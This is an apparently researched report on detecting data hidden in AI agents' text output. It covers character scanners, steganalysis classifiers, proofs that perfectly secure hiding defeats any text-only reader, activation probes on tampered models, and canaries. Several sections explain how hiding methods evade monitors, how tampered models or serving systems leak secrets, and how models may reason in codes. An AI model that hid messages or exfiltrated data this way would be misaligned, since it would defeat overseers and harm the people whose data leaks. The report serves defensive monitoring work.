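Software applies the same test to the ten-thousandth document as to the first, but how much this helps depends on how the data is hidden. Programs find invisible characters almost every time. In laboratory tests, they have caught many messages hidden by older methods, though those tests were often easier than the insurer's problem. They have done no better than guessing on text from the best recent methods.

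### Characters that people can't see

A computer stores text as numbered characters. Some are invisible on screen, and others look identical but have different numbers, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "o". Someone reading a report can't see whether it contains an invisible character or a substituted letter, but a program can check the numbers without judging meaning or style.

*STEGOGUARD-LM*, which tested defences against hidden messages in language models' answers, ran a simple character scanner on 160 answers with invisible characters and the same 160 answers without them. The scanner classified all 320 correctly, so its false-alarm rate on similar text is probably below 2%. Real business mail is more varied, and some languages and many emoji use invisible characters legitimately, so a scanner that flagged every invisible character would raise more false alarms there.

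Software can also convert every outgoing message to a standard form without first deciding whether anything is hidden in it. According to the survey by Yan and colleagues, tricks with spacing, fonts and look-alike characters tend to fail when someone normalises a text, converts the document or copies and pastes it. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested a monitor that automatically normalises agents' outbound messages. After it removed invisible characters and replaced look-alike letters, a program built to extract the hidden data did no better than chance.

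Extra spaces and repeated punctuation are harder to deal with because they have legitimate uses in tables and code. Metere's monitor flagged them but, in its default setting, left them in place. But a cheap program finds invisible characters much better than a manager can by eye, so an insurer has no reason to rely on managers for that.

### Known secrets and random-looking strings

Data loss prevention (DLP) software works well if a secret leaves in its original form and the software has a good list of secrets and patterns. It fails when an agent rewords a diagnosis or converts a password into another format, because the text no longer matches anything on the list. This is why canaries and pattern matching had a recall of 18% in *AgentLeak*.

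Some scanners also look for strings that seem random, because converted or encrypted data usually looks that way. Metere's monitor estimates how much data such a string could hold, and it flagged a suspicious string in all 20 trials. It deliberately overestimates, so it can also flag harmless attachments and random identifiers. An insurer whose reports contain many policy and claim numbers would have to adjust the scanner before it was very useful.

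A payload hidden in ordinary wording contains no known secret or random-looking string. Metere points out that DLP and similar filters check whether a text contains something forbidden, not whether permitted text also carries extra information.

### How a steganalysis classifier learns

A steganalysis classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell stego texts from cover texts. Researchers collect roughly equal numbers of both and split them into three groups: the largest to train the program, the second to adjust it, and the third for a final test. The program gives each new text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also means fewer stego texts are caught. Like the insurer's manager, the classifier has only the one text to judge.

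Yan and colleagues reviewed 60 such methods in August 2026. Of these, 46 used a 2009 collection of tweets, 43 used a 2011 collection of IMDB film reviews, and 31 used a 2017 collection of news articles. None of these collections closely resembles a thirty-page claims report.

The survey lists only five detectors that can use large language models, the earliest from 2024. Hiding methods have moved faster, and most of those published since 2024 work with these models. The five detectors that researchers most often use to test new hiding methods date from 2019 and 2020, so a new method can pass the usual tests by evading old detectors.

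More seriously, a classifier can score well on the usual tests just by recognising machine writing, which wouldn't help the insurer. The cover texts are normally sentences that people wrote, while a language model produces the stego texts by continuing the opening words of those sentences.

*Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (2024) used this design. Versions of GPT-2 generated its stego texts using three older hiding methods, and humans wrote its cover texts. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three methods. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples.

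| Detector | Film reviews | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of seven older classifiers | 73–82% | 71–79% | 67–72% |
| Two small language models, no fine-tuning | 43–54% | 47–51% | 50–56% |
| ChatGPT, given 32 labelled examples | 66–70% | 59–67% | 49–61% |
| The same two small models, fine-tuned | 86–91% | 83–90% | 75–82% |

Another result in the same paper suggests that the shortcut explains some of the high score in the bottom row. A detector trained on a mixture of datasets scored 85.4% on film reviews made with Discop, a hiding method that leaves the model's probability of choosing each word unchanged. Discop's output should therefore have the same statistics as ordinary text from that model. The detector was probably recognising the model's writing, and would also have flagged the model's reviews that hid nothing.

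### When the same model writes both kinds of text

Yan and Murawaki removed this shortcut in their 2026 tests of range coding, the hiding method that their human readers also failed to detect. They used the same language model to write the cover texts and the stego texts, which is much closer to the insurer's situation.

They fine-tuned three detectors based on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that researchers often adapt to classify texts. The detectors scored between 47.7% and 52.6%. On texts produced by another recent method designed to preserve word probabilities, they scored between 47.6% and 51.8%. If each test used 1,000 texts, as the paper's description suggests, guessing would usually score between 46.9% and 53.1%.

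A score near 50% can mean that there was nothing to find or that the detector was weak. These detectors had little training. The paper describes groups of 5,000 texts, with 60% used for training. The detectors processed up to 2,048 texts at a time and went through the training set 20 times, so by those figures, training updated each detector only about 40 times. The experiment also didn't test the detectors on a deliberately flawed hiding method, which a working detector should catch.

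In *STEALTH* (2026), text-only classifiers had little power to find a trace that a detector with access to the generating model did find. Scores near 50% are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that a text contains no detectable trace. The better reason to expect classifiers to fail on range-coding text is mathematical, because a classifier has no difference to learn if the method leaves the probability of every word unchanged.

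The gap between 90% and 50% thus has at least two causes. The older hiding methods changed the model's word choices more, and the older tests let classifiers score higher by recognising machine writing. A detector that scored 90% on human-written film reviews is unlikely to score close to that on reports from an insurer's own agent.

### Smooth writing can be easier to flag

People and classifiers can flag different texts as suspicious. Yan and colleagues trace this finding to 2021 work on VAE-Stega, a method for hiding data in text. Its developers found a conflict between making text with hidden data seem natural to people and making it statistically similar to ordinary text. They called this the Psic effect.

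The conflict arises because people don't always choose the most predictable word. A hiding method that sticks closely to likely words can produce very smooth sentences, but it uses too few unlikely words. A reader sees nothing wrong with any one sentence, but a classifier that has learned how often unlikely words normally appear can detect the shortage.

In the 2024 tests, the best older classifier did better on stego text that was unusually predictable. Perplexity measures how surprising a text's words are to a language model, so lower values mean more predictable text. The human-written film reviews had an average perplexity of about 254. Stego texts from two of the hiding methods were close to that, at 256 and 262, but those from the third averaged only 119. The classifier scored 82% on the third method's texts, compared with 73% and 74% on the other two. News articles showed the same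 pattern.

This evidence is indirect, since perplexity is a poor measure of quality and nobody asked readers to rate these texts. The effect also doesn't always hold. The best fine-tuned language model in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* did about equally well on film reviews from all three hiding methods, and many of the texts the fine-tuned models got wrong were short and very fluent. A better detector may more easily detect text that matches the statistics of human writing but makes little sense.

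Because of the Psic effect, a manager's good opinion of the prose is little indication of what a classifier would find. The two checks can complement each other when the hiding method is crude. The manager may notice a word that makes no sense, while software may detect that the wording is too predictable. Neither check would help against a method that keeps the text sensible and its statistics normal.

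### Asking a language model

The 2024 results in the table are discouraging if the insurer hopes to find hidden messages by simply asking a language model whether each report contains one. Without fine-tuning, the two small models scored close to chance. Some scores were below 50%, possibly because the test counted unusable answers as errors.

One of these models, Llama-7B, caught between 95% and 98% of the stego tweets, but only because it flagged almost everything. ChatGPT had a milder version of the same problem. On one set of film reviews, it caught 93% of the stego texts and had an accuracy of 66.6%. Rearranging the accuracy formula for a half-and-half test gives:

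false-alarm rate = 0.93 + 1 − 2 × 0.666 ≈ 60%

At that rate, it would flag about 6,000 of every 10,000 innocent documents.

Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the results could depend heavily on the instructions. The fine-tuned model Bloomz scored 75.1% on a set of tweets with one version of the instructions, but flagged nothing with another that had no question and used 0 or 1 as the answer. Llama-7B scored about 80% with both. An insurer would have to test the exact model and instructions it planned to use, and test again after changing either.

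The fine-tuned models were more accurate on longer texts. They were right less than 80% of the time on texts under 10 tokens, at least 90% of the time above 20, and every time above 70. But a longer text also gives a detector more machine writing to recognise, so the improvement may have little to do with hidden messages and may not help detect them in a thirty-page report.

These models are all years old, and a current model would probably be much better at noticing strange wording or a sentence that contradicts the rest of a report. One detector in the survey by Yan and colleagues already combines a language model with a store of common-sense knowledge to look for logical inconsistencies in social media posts. But using a more capable model doesn't help if the report makes perfect sense and its word choices are statistically normal.

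Language models are much more useful for finding private information that an agent has paraphrased, as *AgentLeak* showed with its AI judge. An insurer could reasonably use a similar judge to look for customer details in a report, but if the judge finds none, the insurer shouldn't take that as evidence that the report contains no hidden payload.

### What a strict false-alarm limit leaves

*STEGOGUARD-LM* measured what share of stego texts a detector catches when it is allowed very few false alarms. The stego texts were made from answers by the same two language models that wrote the clean answers, so recognising machine writing did not help a detector tell them apart.

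Its detector combined 17 measurements, most of them based on how predictable the words were to two other language models. The researchers trained it on nine topics and tested it on a tenth, repeating this for each of the ten topics. They set the threshold to allow about 1% false alarms, and in testing the detector flagged one of 104 clean answers. The system also included the scanner for invisible characters.

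The table shows the results for 104 answers of each kind. The ranking score is the chance that the system gives a random stego text a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What carried the message | Caught | Share caught | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 104 | 100% | 1.00 |
| The model's choice of tokens | 51 | 49% | 0.99 |
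| Choice of synonyms | 1 | 1% | 0.73 |

The detector missed half of the messages hidden in token choices, despite a nearly perfect ranking score of 0.99. The highest-scoring clean answers determine how high the threshold has to be, and many stego texts scored below it. For messages hidden in synonym choices, the detector flagged one of 104 stego texts and one of 104 clean texts, so a flag at that threshold did not help tell whether an answer contained such a message.

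The synonym messages also carried only one to four bits per answer, which partly explains why they were hard to find. Even at four bits per answer, leaking a 512-bit encryption key would take at least 128 answers. The messages hidden in token choices were far larger, at about one bit per token. This detector therefore did better on the channel that could leak more in a single document.

With a more sensitive threshold, the system stopped all the messages hidden in token choices and 72 of the 104 hidden in synonyms, but it also flagged 35 of the 104 clean answers. At that rate, the insurer would question about a third of the agent's ordinary reports.

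At 10,000 documents a day, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms, which would take one person roughly a day to check. The human reviewer in the earlier example would raise 500. The detector caught about half of the messages hidden in token choices, the same share assumed for that reviewer.

Repeated checks create another difficulty. If an innocent agent sends 300 reports and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is:

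1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) found that when a monitor applied a fixed alarm to each response in simulated streams of innocent responses, the share of streams with at least one false alarm approached 100%. That monitor used more than the text, but false alarms accumulate in the same way for detectors that read only the text. An organisation therefore shouldn't shut down an agent because of a single flag, or treat the flag as proof of tampering.

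### A monitor that flagged everything in its test

Metere's monitor, published in May 2026, is designed for traffic that DLP allows through, meaning messages to a permitted destination that contain no recognisable secret. It covers text, images, audio and the timing of messages. The text tests used nine ways of hiding data, including invisible characters, extra spaces, the order of items in structured data, and the choice of synonyms. The monitor flagged all 180 trials, 20 for each method.

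Flagging a message didn't always stop it. With the default setting, hidden data in spaces, punctuation, synonyms and random-looking strings still got through in full. Metere chose this setting so that a new installation wouldn't damage legitimate messages. A stricter setting destroyed the hidden data in all nine cases by altering the text.

The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, so the 100% detection rate is hard to interpret. A monitor that flagged every message would also score 100%. The missing rate matters most for synonyms, because many words in ordinary writing have them. *STEGOGUARD-LM* caught only 1% of synonym messages with false alarms held near 1%. Metere's result doesn't contradict that, since his test had no such limit and used different examples.

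Metere also wrote the attacks and the defence, and the company behind the paper, Enclawed, makes the monitor. The results show that the monitor recognises the hiding methods it was built for, but not how it would do against an unfamiliar one. Metere accepts that some methods are undetectable in principle, so the defence relies more on altering messages than on recognising suspicious ones.

The design assumes that nobody has taken over the computer running the monitor. The text monitor can't inspect interactive message elements or message metadata, and no version can stop an agent from conveying a single bit by choosing whether to send anything. The monitor would help the insurer remove crude formatting tricks, but its test results are no reason to trust a report that it passes.

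### Unfamiliar methods, topics and models

Laboratory tests usually give a classifier plenty of labelled examples of the hiding method it has to detect. *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021) calls this "unusually favorable" to the detector. An insurer has no examples of an attacker's stego texts, so it would have to train a classifier on published methods and hope that the attacker's method left similar traces.

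A detector trained on one hiding method sometimes works on another. In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Llama-7B lost very little accuracy when trained on one of two similar methods and tested on the other. With both methods, however, GPT-2 wrote the texts containing hidden data and people wrote the cover texts, so some of what carried over could be the ability to recognize machine writing. Even training on the right method may not be enough. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, a separate detector trained only on synonym-based hiding had a ranking score of 0.74, barely above the general detector's 0.73.

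A change of topic reduced performance more. Llama-7B did considerably worse when trained on one collection of texts and tested on another, particularly with tweets, whose fragmented style is normal on Twitter but would look suspicious in a film review. The detector trained on a mixture of datasets wrongly flagged 5.3% of human-written film reviews and 12.4% of human-written news texts. With 10,000 human-written documents a day, that difference would mean about 700 more false alarms daily.

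Detection can also look too easy when the model doesn't suit the topic. The 2021 paper first tested an earlier hiding method on news articles, using GPT-2, which had been trained on web pages. Classifiers could easily tell the results from real news, probably because GPT-2's output didn't read like journalism. The paper then switched to web text for a fairer test. An insurer could make the same mistake by testing a detector on stego texts from one model and innocent reports from another.

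*STEGOGUARD-LM* tested its detector on new topics, but the detector had already trained on text from both source models and on each hiding method. The results therefore don't show how well it would work after an agent's vendor replaces the model. The new model's ordinary reports might be more predictable than the old one's, and a detector could start flagging most of them or almost none.

The insurer can measure the detector's false-alarm rate by running it on several hundred recent reports that the insurer has good reason to think contain no hidden data. It could repeat the test whenever the model or the type of report changes. It can't measure recall in the same way, because it doesn't know which hiding method an attacker would use.

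## Is there a limit that no reader of the text can pass?

For some hiding methods, the insurer can work out a detector's recall without testing it. If a method leaves every possible report exactly as probable as it would be without hidden data, any reader's recall equals that reader's false-alarm rate, which means the reader is guessing. This is a mathematical result that applies to anyone who sees only the text, whether a person or a future AI model. The conditions are too demanding for a careless agent to meet, but someone who has taken over the software that runs an agent could meet them.

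### When the two kinds of text have the same probabilities

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test, an approach first presented in 1998. The warden sees a text and has to choose between two explanations: either it is ordinary, or it carries a hidden message. Each explanation gives every possible text a certain probability. Cachin measured how far apart the two sets of probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

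KL divergence = Σ P(cover) × log(P(cover) ÷ P(stego))

The sum is over every possible text. P(cover) is the probability of that text when nothing is hidden, and P(stego) is its probability when a message is hidden. If the two are equal for every text, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the divergence is zero. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure, because the warden does no better than someone who guesses without seeing the text.

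Any way of reviewing reports amounts to a list of the reports that the reader would flag. Suppose the reports on the manager's list make up 5% of the agent's innocent output. If hiding a message leaves every report as probable as before, they also make up 5% of the output with hidden messages. A cleverer reader would have a different list, but the two percentages for that list would again equal each other.

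Further analysis doesn't help, because processing a text, for example by counting its words or giving it a suspicion score, can't increase the divergence between the two kinds of text. This is a standard result in Cachin's paper, and it means that a divergence of zero stays at zero. Learning how an attacker's method works would not help the insurer's reader either, because the result already assumes a warden who knows everything except the key.

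### Readers with limited computing power

Perfect security holds even against a reader with unlimited computing power. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proposed a more practical standard, first published in 2002, that considers only readers with realistic computing power. They describe it as a game in which the warden knows the hiding method and all earlier messages, and even chooses what to hide. The warden then receives either stego texts or ordinary ones and has to say which. The score is:

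advantage = |recall − false-alarm rate|

A system is secure if every efficient warden's advantage becomes negligible as the key gets longer. In Yan and Murawaki's test, for example, the people who read the Llama-2 texts had an advantage of 1.2 percentage points, well within chance.

Hopper and colleagues proved that secure systems of this kind exist if and only if the sender can produce samples of normal communication and one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. A technique that could expose every hidden message would therefore prove that they do not.

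The normal communication must also be unpredictable enough to hide data in. If an agent's report could be worded in only one way, the wording could not carry hidden data. This is why Lampson's remedy works for a bill but not for a thirty-page report.

The definition covers whole sequences of messages, because a series can look suspicious even when each message looks normal. In an example from Hopper and colleagues, an odd number on one numbered data packet is unremarkable, but a warden would become very suspicious if every packet had one.

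### When hiding leaves a small trace

A less careful method changes the probabilities slightly. As an invented example, suppose an agent begins its summary with "Overall" in 50% of innocent reports and 60% of reports with hidden messages, and there is no other difference. The divergence is:

0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.02 nats

A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. As Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, explain, the KL divergence limits the performance of the best detector that a warden can build. One way to calculate the limit starts with the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between recall and false-alarm rate that any list of flagged texts could produce. By definition:

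false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

A result called Pinsker's inequality, which Yan and Murawaki use in a version for bits, then gives:

total variation distance ≤ √(KL divergence in nats ÷ 2)

For 0.02 nats, the square root is 0.1, so a reader with a false-alarm rate of 5% can catch at most 15% of the reports with hidden messages. On a test where half the reports have hidden messages, no reader could expect to score above 55%. With one hidden payload among 10,000 documents a day, as in the earlier example, a reader at the 15% limit would catch about one payload a week and raise about 3,300 false alarms for each catch.

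Actual readers may do worse than the limit. In the example, someone could keep false alarms at 5% by flagging a random tenth of the reports that begin with "Overall", but would catch only 6% of the hidden messages. If the insurer wanted no false alarms at all, a separate inequality in Cachin's paper shows that even the best reader would miss at least 98%:

miss rate ≥ e^(−0.02) ≈ 0.98

### A hundred reports

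If an agent hides data in the same way in 100 independent reports, the small divergences add up to 2 nats, and the square root becomes 1. The lower bound on the sum of the two error rates is then zero, so it no longer guarantees the sender any protection.

The sender may escape detection, but in this example a simple count would often work. About 50 of 100 innocent reports would begin with "Overall", compared with about 60 of 100 reports with hidden messages. A program that raised an alarm at 59 or more would wrongly flag about 4% of innocent batches and catch about 62% of batches with hidden messages. With batches of 500 and a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it would catch more than 99%. Cachin proved more generally that, for a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test's miss rate falls exponentially as the number of independent messages grows.

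A manager who approved the reports one at a time would be very unlikely to notice the extra uses of "Overall". A program could notice them if it knew what to count. The best possible reader in these calculations does know, because it has both sets of probabilities exactly. The insurer might have a good record of how its agent normally writes, but it wouldn't know what an attacker's method changes.

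The calculation also assumes that either all the reports contain hidden data or none do. If a stolen encryption key fits in one report, only that report needs to contain hidden data, and the total divergence is at most 0.02 nats no matter how many clean reports the insurer also examines.

Length affects detection in much the same way as volume. If a hiding method adds 0.00004 nats of divergence per token, a 500-token email has a divergence of 0.02 nats, as before. A thirty-page report of about 20,000 tokens has 0.8 nats, which raises the maximum recall from 15% to about 68% at the same false-alarm rate. Longer reports can give software a much better chance of detecting an imperfect method. Neither length nor volume helps against a perfect method, because the divergence remains zero.

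### The square-root law

A sender who wants to avoid detection over many reports has to hide less data in each one. For small changes in wording, the divergence grows with the square of the change. In the example, if "Overall" appeared in 51% of the reports with hidden messages instead of 60%, the divergence would fall from 0.02 nats to 0.0002. A hundred such reports would then be about as hard to detect as one report at 60%. If the amount of hidden data is proportional to the change in wording, each report carries a tenth as much, so the hundred together carry only ten times as much as the one report at 60%.

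Under the square-root law that Ker and colleagues developed, the amount of data a sender can hide safely grows with the square root of the amount of cover material. If an agent could safely hide 8 bits in one report, it would need 64², or 4,096, reports to hide a 512-bit encryption key, because the key is 64 times as long.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested the law with four detection methods and various sizes of payload and cover, and found that the results fitted it closely. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proved the law for covers that follow a simplified statistical model, assuming that the sender makes each change independently of the others.

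However, the law applies only to imperfect hiding. According to the 2009 paper, the capacity of a perfectly secure method grows in direct proportion to the cover material, so 100 reports can safely carry 100 times as much hidden data as one. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt" because some theoretical models allow this faster growth. It attributes the difference largely to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

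Perfect hiding seems unrealistic for photographs because nobody knows the exact probability of every possible photograph, and Barni and colleagues conclude that all practical hiding methods for digital media are imperfect. AI-written text is different because a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token as it writes. Yan and colleagues compare six methods with security proofs and report that four leave those probabilities unchanged at every step. Against these four, the insurer can't rely on the square-root law. The classifiers in the last section that scored about 50% on range-coding text did as well as the theory allows.

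### Which leaks meet the conditions?

The theorems apply only to hidden payloads. A reader can recognise private data that is in plain view or paraphrased, whatever its probability, because it is part of the report's meaning. Data in a web request isn't in the report.

A hidden payload has this mathematical protection only if the sender and receiver share a key and the sender controls how the words are chosen. A language model doesn't normally have that control, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token and the serving system picks one at random according to those probabilities. The table shows how this affects different kinds of leaking agent.

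| Why the agent leaks | Shared key | Control over the random choice of words | Can the theorems apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | No | No | No |
| Instructions planted in material it reads | Possibly, but the key would be in that material | No | Not as they stand |
| Someone altered the model but not the serving system | Possibly | Not directly | Unclear |
| Someone altered the serving system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

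An outsider who plants instructions in a claimant's document faces two obstacles. First, the agent can change what it writes but doesn't control the random choice, so its wording will probably differ from its usual wording. Second, any key in the instructions is also in the insurer's record of what the agent read. The theorems assume a warden who lacks the key, but a reviewer with that record might find it.

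Such an attack also depends on the model's own ability to hide information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2025 research as showing early signs of this ability. Models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse on more complex text. Those models are now at least about a year old, and language models have improved considerably since, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. But greater skill alone wouldn't give a model control over the serving system.

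Both conditions can hold if someone has altered the serving system, because the altered software can contain the key and makes the random choice. Such tampering is probably much rarer than carelessness or prompt injection because it requires access to the provider's systems, or to the insurer's if the insurer runs the model itself. Reading more carefully would not help the manager detect data hidden this way.

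### What counts as normal?

Perfect security is always relative to some accepted norm. Cachin gives the example of a message encrypted so well that it looks like random bits. If the prisoners normally exchanged random bits, the message would be perfectly hidden, but no warden would allow such letters. An insurer that blocks unreadable attachments relies on the same point.

For the recent text methods, the norm is the language model's own output. This is a weakness if the sender has to pass for a person. Yan and Murawaki separate the gap between stego text and the text that normally passes through the channel into two parts:

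total gap ≤ gap between normal text and the model's text + gap between the model's text and the stego text

A perfect method reduces the second gap to zero but doesn't change the first. A prisoner who used GPT-2 to write love letters could have perfect security in theory and still arouse suspicion, because GPT-2 doesn't write the way a prisoner in love would. Yan and colleagues therefore list the usual security tests among the field's unsolved problems.

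An AI agent largely removes this weakness. The manager expects a report written by a model, so the first gap is close to zero as well. The stego text still has to match what the model writes under the insurer's settings and instructions. If the agent normally avoided unlikely words and its reports suddenly contained many, the proof would no longer apply. Someone who controls the serving system can see those settings, but the manager usually can't.

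A reader may also not know what normal output looks like. Anwar and colleagues describe this problem in the reasoning that models write before answering. To collect examples of innocent reasoning, researchers would need to know already which examples contain hidden messages, which is what they are trying to find out. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models. Anwar and colleagues show a strangely worded passage by OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at a code.

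The insurer has a milder version of this problem. It can collect old reports, but if someone tampered with the agent before the first of them, the collection is contaminated, and a program trained on it would learn to treat the hidden messages as normal. Anwar and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a sample of innocent text, but it examines how a message affects what its readers can do, so it goes beyond reading the text.

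### Does any of this work outside the laboratory?

One objection is that proofs describe ideal systems, while real systems fail. The survey by Yan and colleagues supports this objection by listing nine open problems, most of them practical.

Several things make it hard for the receiver to recover the message. Many methods require the receiver to run the same model as the sender and reproduce its probabilities. But a hosted model can give slightly different probabilities for the same request, and even a small difference can corrupt the decoded message. The receiver's software may also divide the text into tokens differently from the sender's. Fixes exist for this token mismatch, but Yan and colleagues report that none combines a security proof with high capacity. In one provably secure fix, the capacity falls to zero when the model can choose from its full vocabulary.

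The receiver may need the sender's prompt as well. That would be a serious obstacle in the insurer's case, because the agent writes its report from confidential claims records that an outsider doesn't have. Sending the prompt separately would create a second secret channel, which could also be discovered. Some newer methods don't require the receiver to have the model, though Yan and colleagues say researchers have barely explored them.

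These failures benefit the insurer by making successful theft less likely, but they don't help the manager detect hidden data. If the receiver can't decode a payload, the report still looks normal and the manager still approves it. The failures therefore lower the prevalence of working hidden payloads without raising the manager's recall.

Only a few of the problems produce signs a reader can find, such as an abrupt ending or a weak model's odd phrasing. Current models write much better than those in most of these experiments, so odd phrasing is likely to become a less useful sign.

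Yan and colleagues also list limited capacity, because text holds far less hidden data than images or video. How much this protects the insurer depends on the size of the data it needs to keep secret. At about one bit per token, the rate in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, a 20,000-token report could hold 39 encryption keys of 512 bits each. A 10-megabyte customer database, at 80 million bits, would take about 4,000 such reports.

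## What can be detected with access to more than the text?

The mathematical limit on detection applies only to someone who sees nothing but the text. Suppose a clerk tosses a coin 512 times but, instead of recording the results, writes down a stolen encryption key as heads and tails. A random key looks just like coin tosses, so nobody could detect the fraud from the list alone. Someone with a video of the tosses would detect it quickly, because about half of the entries would be wrong.

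The honest and dishonest lists have the same probabilities on their own, but not when each is paired with its video. An overseer of an AI agent may have similar evidence, such as the model's internal activity or a record of the random choices behind each word. It can also help to plant fake records among the real ones, or to observe how the recipient of a message behaves. Some of this evidence is available only to the company that runs the model.

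### Inside the model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the activations, and the probe learns the weights (the w's) and the constant b from labelled examples. A score above zero means "yes". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each layer produces 4,096 activations per token.

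Because a probe is so simple, it finds only information that is easy to read off the activations. This suits the insurer's problem because a model that hides a secret in its answer has to carry that secret through to the layers that determine its words. A secret that is in the model's input but not used in the answer is much less likely to be carried that far.

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, trained open models to hide a four-letter secret, taken from the user's request, in fluent text that only someone with a key could decode. They then gave tampered and original versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B 1,000 requests that differed in style from those used in the tampering, each with a different secret. They trained probes on 800 of the requests and tested them on the other 200.

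One set of probes was designed to predict each hidden bit for a defender who already knew the hiding scheme. At the final layer, these probes were generally right 95% to 100% of the time on tampered models and about 60% of the time on the original models, compared with 50% for guessing. They did badly on one of the four hiding schemes.

The insurer wouldn't know how the model hid the secret, so the other set of probes, which didn't use that information, is more relevant. Their reconstructions of the secret from the activations were closer to the real one in tampered models than in the originals, but the difference was smaller than with the first set.

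Westphal and colleagues also ran a control test in which nobody could recover the secret from the text, even with the key. The similarity between the probes' reconstructions and the real secret, where 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.35 in the original Llama to between 0.42 and 0.52 in the tampered versions. In Ministral, it roughly doubled, to about 0.5, when the tampering added a small set of new weights. It fell slightly when the tampering retrained the whole model, so the probes would have missed those versions.

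These probes test whether a model has been compromised, not whether a particular report contains hidden data. The insurer could run such a test before deployment, using made-up policy numbers as the secrets. But the experiment presented its secrets in the same format used when tampering with the model. The insurer wouldn't know what kind of data or wording triggers the hiding, so its test might never trigger it.

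Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, repeated the exercise on five open models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. They used a threshold meant to flag an original model 5% of the time. A linear probe and a small neural network each flagged four of the five tampered models, and together they flagged all five. An attacker could train a model to evade both, but a specially built set of test requests restored detection.

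The 5% rate comes from models with no extra training. Many companies retrain a model for their own work, which also changes its activations. Before relying on these probes, the insurer would want to know how often they flag a model retrained for legitimate reasons.

### Catching a theft before the first word

Activations can also help an overseer check individual requests. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built a monitor for agents that hold passwords and keys while reading untrusted material. After the model reads a request, the monitor measures how far activity in the model's later layers departs from normal. A small neural network then classifies the request before the model writes anything. This method is more complicated than a linear probe because of the added network, but it uses the same kind of evidence.

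The table compares the monitor with four methods that read the model's output, all tested on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A ranking score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Ranking score | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for the secret | 0.73 | 8% |
| Approximate search | 0.80 | 11% |
| Comparison of meaning | 0.90 | 9% |
| LlamaGuard, a general safety classifier | 0.85 | 18% |
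| Activation monitor | 0.998 | 1.5% |

The monitor also did well on attacks that asked the model to reword or convert the secret, while the text-based methods became less accurate on them. On a mixture of public prompt-injection tests, it caught 88% of attacks with the same 1.5% false-alarm rate. At 10,000 requests a day, that rate would still produce about 150 false alarms daily.

Chauhan and Revankar describe these as controlled laboratory results and have not tested whether a monitor trained on one model works on another. The monitor examines activity immediately after the request, so it may be detecting requests that ask for passwords rather than the hiding of a password. A tampered model could leak data in response to an ordinary request, and such a monitor would then have much less to detect.

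The monitor doesn't cover passwords that an agent puts in its tool calls, a gap that Chauhan and Revankar call "a severe structural blind spot". Many of the published leaks were sent out through web requests, so an insurer would need to inspect those requests separately.

Both kinds of check require access to the model's activations. The plain-language summary of *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* gives the example of a bank or hospital that has this access because it runs an open model on its own servers. An insurer that buys access to a closed model would have to rely on the provider to run the checks.

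Even full access to a model's activations may not reveal hidden data if someone has altered the serving system but not the model, because a probe would then be examining a model that was working normally.

### Fake passwords and running totals

Customers of a closed model can't see its activations, but they do control which records their agent reads. That is enough for planting canaries. Chauhan and Revankar generated fake passwords and keys that resembled real ones and placed them where the model would see them. If a thief can't tell the fakes from the real ones and takes one at random, then:

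chance of detection = canaries ÷ (canaries + real secrets) × chance of recognising a leaked canary

In a small set of scenarios, their scanner recognised 99% of leaked canaries. With four canaries and one real password, the chance of detection would be:

4/5 × 0.99 ≈ 79%

The chance could fall to zero if anything shows which password is real, such as a label or a tool that accepts only one of them.

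On the public prompt-injection tests, scanning for canaries caught only 30% of attacks but raised no false alarms. A fuller version of the system for closed models, without the activation monitor, caught 71% with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The complete system caught 94% with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. An insurer without access to activations could therefore still get considerable protection against such attacks.

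The insurer could put a canary, such as a fake login, in an agent's records and watch for anyone trying to use it. An attempt would be strong evidence of a leak, even if the agent had hidden the payload too well for a scanner to recognise the canary inside it. If each agent had a different fake login, the attempt would also show which agent's records had leaked.

However, the alarm comes after the data has gone, and only if the thief tries to use the fake item. A thief who wanted one real customer's diagnosis might never do so.

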